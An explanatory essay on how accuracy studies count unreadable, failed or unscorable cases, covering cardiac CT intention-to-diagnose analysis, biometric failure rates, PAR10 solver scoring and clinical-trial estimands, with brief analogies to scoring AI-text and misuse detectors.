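A CT scan of the heart can show whether an artery has narrowed dangerously, but some images are too blurred to read. Studies of the scan's accuracy compare it with catheter angiography, an invasive test whose result doctors treat as correct. The usual two-by-two table has no place for unreadable scans, so a three-by-two table adds a row for them. Here is a hypothetical study of 200 patients.

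| Scan result | Narrowed artery | No narrowed artery |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 88 | 9 |
| Negative | 2 | 81 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 10 |

If the analyst drops the last row, sensitivity is 88 of 90, or 98%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients with a negative scan, is 81 of 90, or 90%. Under the "intention to diagnose" rule, the analyst instead keeps every patient the doctors set out to diagnose, and counts an unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient has a narrowed artery and as a false positive if not. Sensitivity then falls to 88% and specificity to 81%.

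In *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz (2013) measured how reported accuracy changes when unreadable scans are dropped instead of counted as errors. The work was first published with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey in the BMJ in 2012. The 120 eligible studies varied greatly in how they handled unreadable scans, and 26 gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both ways. Dropping the unreadable scans raised sensitivity from 92.7% to 98.2%. A positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1 with those scans dropped and by 4.4 with them counted as errors. For a patient with even odds before the scan, a positive result would mean a 90% chance of disease by the first figure and 81% by the second.

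*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies with a different statistical model and compared four rules.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
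| Counted as errors (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

A hospital could follow either of the middle two rules, by sending every patient with an unreadable scan for catheter angiography or by sending them all home. No hospital could follow the last rule, intention to diagnose, because getting every unreadable case wrong would require knowing who was ill. That rule is therefore a penalty, harsher than any single policy for unreadable scans.

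### Whether dropping them is a mistake

Ma and colleagues object that intention to diagnose can make a test look worse than it is. If unreadable scans are missing at random, given whether the patient has the disease, the readable ones give unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If true sensitivity is 70% and one scan in ten is unreadable, dropping the unreadable scans gives 70%, while intention to diagnose gives 63% (0.9 × 70%). In simulations with these rates and a true specificity of 90%, intention to diagnose put both measures about 12% below their true values.

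All the simulations made that assumption, so they can't show whether it holds for real scans. Calcium in an artery wall can make a scan unreadable, and it could also make a barely readable scan more error-prone. Even if the assumption holds, dropping unreadable scans can distort precision. When healthy patients had unreadable scans twice as often as sick ones, dropping those scans made the disease look more common than it was, and precision came out about 3% too high.

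The dispute is partly about what "sensitivity" means, and both figures in the example are correct under different definitions. Ma and colleagues want the share of sick patients the scan would detect if every image were readable, which is 70%. Intention to diagnose gives the share it did detect, which is 63%.

The choice also affects comparisons between groups and machines. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (Haase, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled data on 5,332 patients, 554 of whom had unreadable scans. In the intention-to-diagnose analysis, the scan was less accurate in women than in men (an AUROC of 0.874 against 0.907). Without the unreadable scans, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Women had higher heart rates during the scan, and heart rate was the only factor significantly associated with an unreadable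 result, so dropping those scans would hide a problem that women are more likely to face.

It would also hide most of the benefit of newer scanners. The shares of patients classified correctly below come from the published counts.

| Scanner | Unreadable scans | Correct, unreadable counted as errors | Correct, unreadable dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 detector rows | 11.5% | 79.3% | 89.6% |
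| More than 64 detector rows | 2.9% | 88.5% | 91.1% |

The newer scanners lead by nine percentage points if unreadable scans count as errors, but by less than two if they don't.

### What medical guidelines require

*STARD 2015*, a 30-item checklist for reports on diagnostic accuracy, covers how researchers handle indeterminate results (item 15) and missing data (item 16), but lets them choose the rule. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide to item 15, gives the example of a study that counted an indeterminate result as negative if the patient turned out to have appendicitis. This is the intention-to-diagnose approach.

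Many researchers don't report how they handled indeterminate results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies that European Radiology published in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than a fifth included this information. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, reporting as a whole has become more complete since the first STARD checklist in 2003. The low rate for this item shows that a checklist can achieve little if journals don't enforce it.

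*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, is also nonbinding but more specific. It recommends that researchers report how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, how many they included in the final analysis, and how many they left out. It also recommends giving the number of ambiguous results separately for people with and without the disease, which fills in the third row of the table.

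The FDA warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the estimates. It suggests, as one option, reporting two sets of figures, one counting those results as positive and the other counting them as negative. The middle two rows of Ma and colleagues' comparison give these figures for the heart scans, so readers can see what each policy would achieve.

If doctors have already settled on a policy for unreadable scans, one set of results is enough. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a 2025 study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, reports that 78 of 285 arteries could not be evaluated. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and precision from 56% to 27%, but a negative scan was still right 95% of the time. These figures are consistent with counting all 78 as positive, which would have been correct for about eight of them. That rule suits a scan meant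 to rule out disease because it never gives an unreadable artery a false all-clear, though it adds about 70 false alarms.

### People whom a biometric system cannot process

A fingerprint or face recognition system can fail before it compares anything. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) distinguishes two such failures. A failure to enrol means the system cannot create a stored reference for a person, perhaps because worn fingertips give poor prints. A failure to acquire means it cannot get a usable sample when someone later tries to use the system.

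A vendor can improve the comparison results by making these failures more common. As ISO/IEC point out, stricter quality requirements at enrolment turn more people away and make comparisons more accurate for those who remain. The standard therefore has a generalised false reject rate, which counts everyone the system fails to recognise. For a system that allows one attempt, it is

FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNMR,

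where FTE is the failure-to-enrol rate, FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate, and FNMR is the false non-match rate, the share of completed comparisons in which the system wrongly rejects the right person.

Consider two hypothetical fingerprint locks, one with a strict quality check and one with a lenient check.

| Measure | Strict lock | Lenient lock |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to enrol | 8% | 1% |
| Failure to acquire | 5% | 1% |
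| False non-match rate | 1% | 4% |
| Generalised false reject rate | 13.5% | 5.9% |

The strict lock wrongly keeps out 135 of 1,000 employees: 80 cannot enrol, 46 enrol but get no usable reading at the door, and 9 fail the comparison. The lenient lock wrongly keeps out 59, although its false non-match rate is four times as high.

Failures to enrol people or read their fingers also make a lock less likely to admit an impostor, who gets in only if the lock reads the impostor's finger and both the impostor and the person impersonated have enrolled. A lock that enrolled nobody would never admit an impostor, just as a detector that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. If each lock wrongly accepts 0.1% of completed comparisons between different people, the generalised false accept rate is 0.080% for the strict lock and 0.097% for the lenient one.

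Biometric testers count a failure as whatever the system does when it fails. A biometric lock stays shut if it can't get a reading, for example, so testers count that as a rejection. This raises the false rejection rate and lowers the false acceptance rate, whereas the intention-to-diagnose approach in medicine raises both the false positive and false negative rates. The US standards agency NIST does something similar to the biometric testers in its face recognition tests, where it assigns a low similarity score to any comparison involving an image that the software failed to process.

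When police search for a face on a watchlist, a typical rule described by ISO/IEC treats a failure to acquire as a search that found nobody, so a wanted person who hides their face counts as missed. The standard requires testers to report how they generalised the rates. They may exclude data only for causes fixed in advance, regardless of the comparison scores. Operators of misuse monitors must also decide how to count conversations that receive no score.

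### Problems that a solver does not finish

Organisers of algorithm competitions give each program, or solver, a time limit per problem. A solver that reaches the limit might have finished a second later or never, so its running time is unknown. Many researchers use a penalised average called PAR10, which counts an unsolved problem as ten times the limit. With a penalty factor k, a time limit T and n problems, u of them unsolved, the score is

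PARk = (total time on solved problems + k × T × u) / n.

Critics object that the choice of factor can decide which solver wins. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds. A fast solver finishes 90 of 100 problems, averaging 100 seconds each, and a thorough one finishes 95, averaging 400 seconds each.

| Penalty factor | Fast solver | Thorough solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 s | 430 s |
| 2 | 290 s | 480 s |
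| 10 | 1,090 s | 880 s |

The ranking of the two solvers reverses at a penalty factor of 5.8. The SAT Competition, for programs that solve logical formulas, has used a factor of 2, which would favour the fast solver, while PAR10 favours the thorough one. Ten unsolved problems account for 1,000 of the fast solver's 1,090 seconds under PAR10, so the score is a poor measure of its speed.

The computer scientists Jakob Bossek, Pascal Kerschke and Heike Trautmann proposed treating the share of failed runs and the running time of successful ones as separate objectives. This avoids an arbitrary factor, but it may not show which solver is better overall, since each solver in the example is better on one measure.

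Failure scores need no penalty factor like PAR10's, because recall and the FPR both have a worst possible value. But scoring a failure as a 100% FPR can dominate an average, as the PAR10 penalty does. If a detector has a 2% FPR at the required recall on nine datasets and cannot reach that recall on the tenth, its average FPR is 11.8%, and it would rank behind a detector with an 11% FPR on all ten.

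### Deciding in advance what to estimate

Clinical trials have the most explicit framework for these choices. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, adopted the guideline E9(R1). It requires investigators to define the exact quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose an analysis. The definition covers how they will treat "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what an outcome means or whether it exists.

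The guideline distinguishes these events from missing data. A patient who dies has no later blood pressure, but a patient who skips an appointment has one that nobody recorded. An infeasible cell differs from a crashed run in the same way.

Suppose 100 patients in a pain trial take a new drug, and 30 of them also take a stronger rescue drug. Relief is reported by 49 of the 70 patients who take only the new drug and by 24 of the 30 who take both. The new drug's success rate depends on how the investigators handle the results of the patients who take both.

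A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Success means relief without rescue, so the rate is 49%. A failure score works in much the same way for precision and joint targets, where the zero is a penalty, but not for an FPR limit alone, where zero is the correct value. The effects also differ in size, since one patient who needs rescue lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point, while four benign prompts with the top score reduce the five-score judge's recall on a whole dataset from 60% to zero.

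A hypothetical strategy estimates how many patients would have had relief if no rescue drug had been available. Nobody observed this, so based on the data alone the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, and investigators need further assumptions to narrow that range. A fallback threshold also describes a situation that did not arise, since the judge's 60% recall would be correct if the limit were 4%. But the fallback changes the limit, whereas a hypothetical strategy would keep the 1% limit and estimate recall without the ties. Developers can sometimes test that case directly, as Chegini and colleagues did by scoring QwQ-32B with token probabilities instead of its stated confidence.

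The fallback is arguably closer to another of the guideline's strategies, treatment policy, which counts relief whether or not the patient took the rescue drug. Under that strategy, the success rate is 73%. This approach makes sense if doctors would offer the rescue drug in ordinary practice, just as a fallback makes sense if the operator would accept a 4% FPR.

A principal-stratum strategy considers only patients who would not need rescue under either of the treatments compared. Its counterpart in system evaluation is an average over the datasets on which every system reached the target. An evaluator can list these datasets because every system can run on every dataset, whereas trial investigators can't see which patients belong to the group because each patient normally receives only one treatment. But while the group stays the same in a trial of two treatments, the list of datasets may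 shrink whenever someone adds a system, as it did when ZeroGPT's failures removed RADAR's two best domains.

A feasible-only average resembles the 70% success rate among the 70 patients who took no rescue drug, and does not match this strategy. Patients who take no rescue drug while on a placebo may differ from those who take none while on the tested drug, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the tested drug's effect.

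### A deployed system or a method's potential

A hospital has to do something with patients whose scans are unreadable. When evaluating a deployed system, the evaluator should therefore score each failure according to what the system and its operator will do in that case. If the FPR limit is binding, a detector with no usable threshold should receive a failure score. If the operator has not decided what to do with cases that receive no score, the FDA's two sets of figures show the consequences of either choice. Results at a fallback threshold describe the deployed system only if the operator is willing to relax the limit.

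An engineer deciding whether a method is worth improving needs to know how well it would work without the obstacle. Intention to diagnose and failure scores can badly understate that performance. Haase and colleagues' data suggest that dropping the failures can give a fair forecast. The older scanners classified 89.6% of patients correctly when only readable scans were counted. The newer scanners, which eliminated most unreadable scans, classified 88.5% correctly with every patient counted. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of patients may have differed and the newer machines may also have produced better images.

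That forecast was possible because the older scanners still produced readable images for nearly nine in ten patients. An infeasible cell has no such usable subset, because the ties or overlap affect the whole dataset. To find out how well the method could perform there, the developer has to fix the scores and rerun the test at the original limit.
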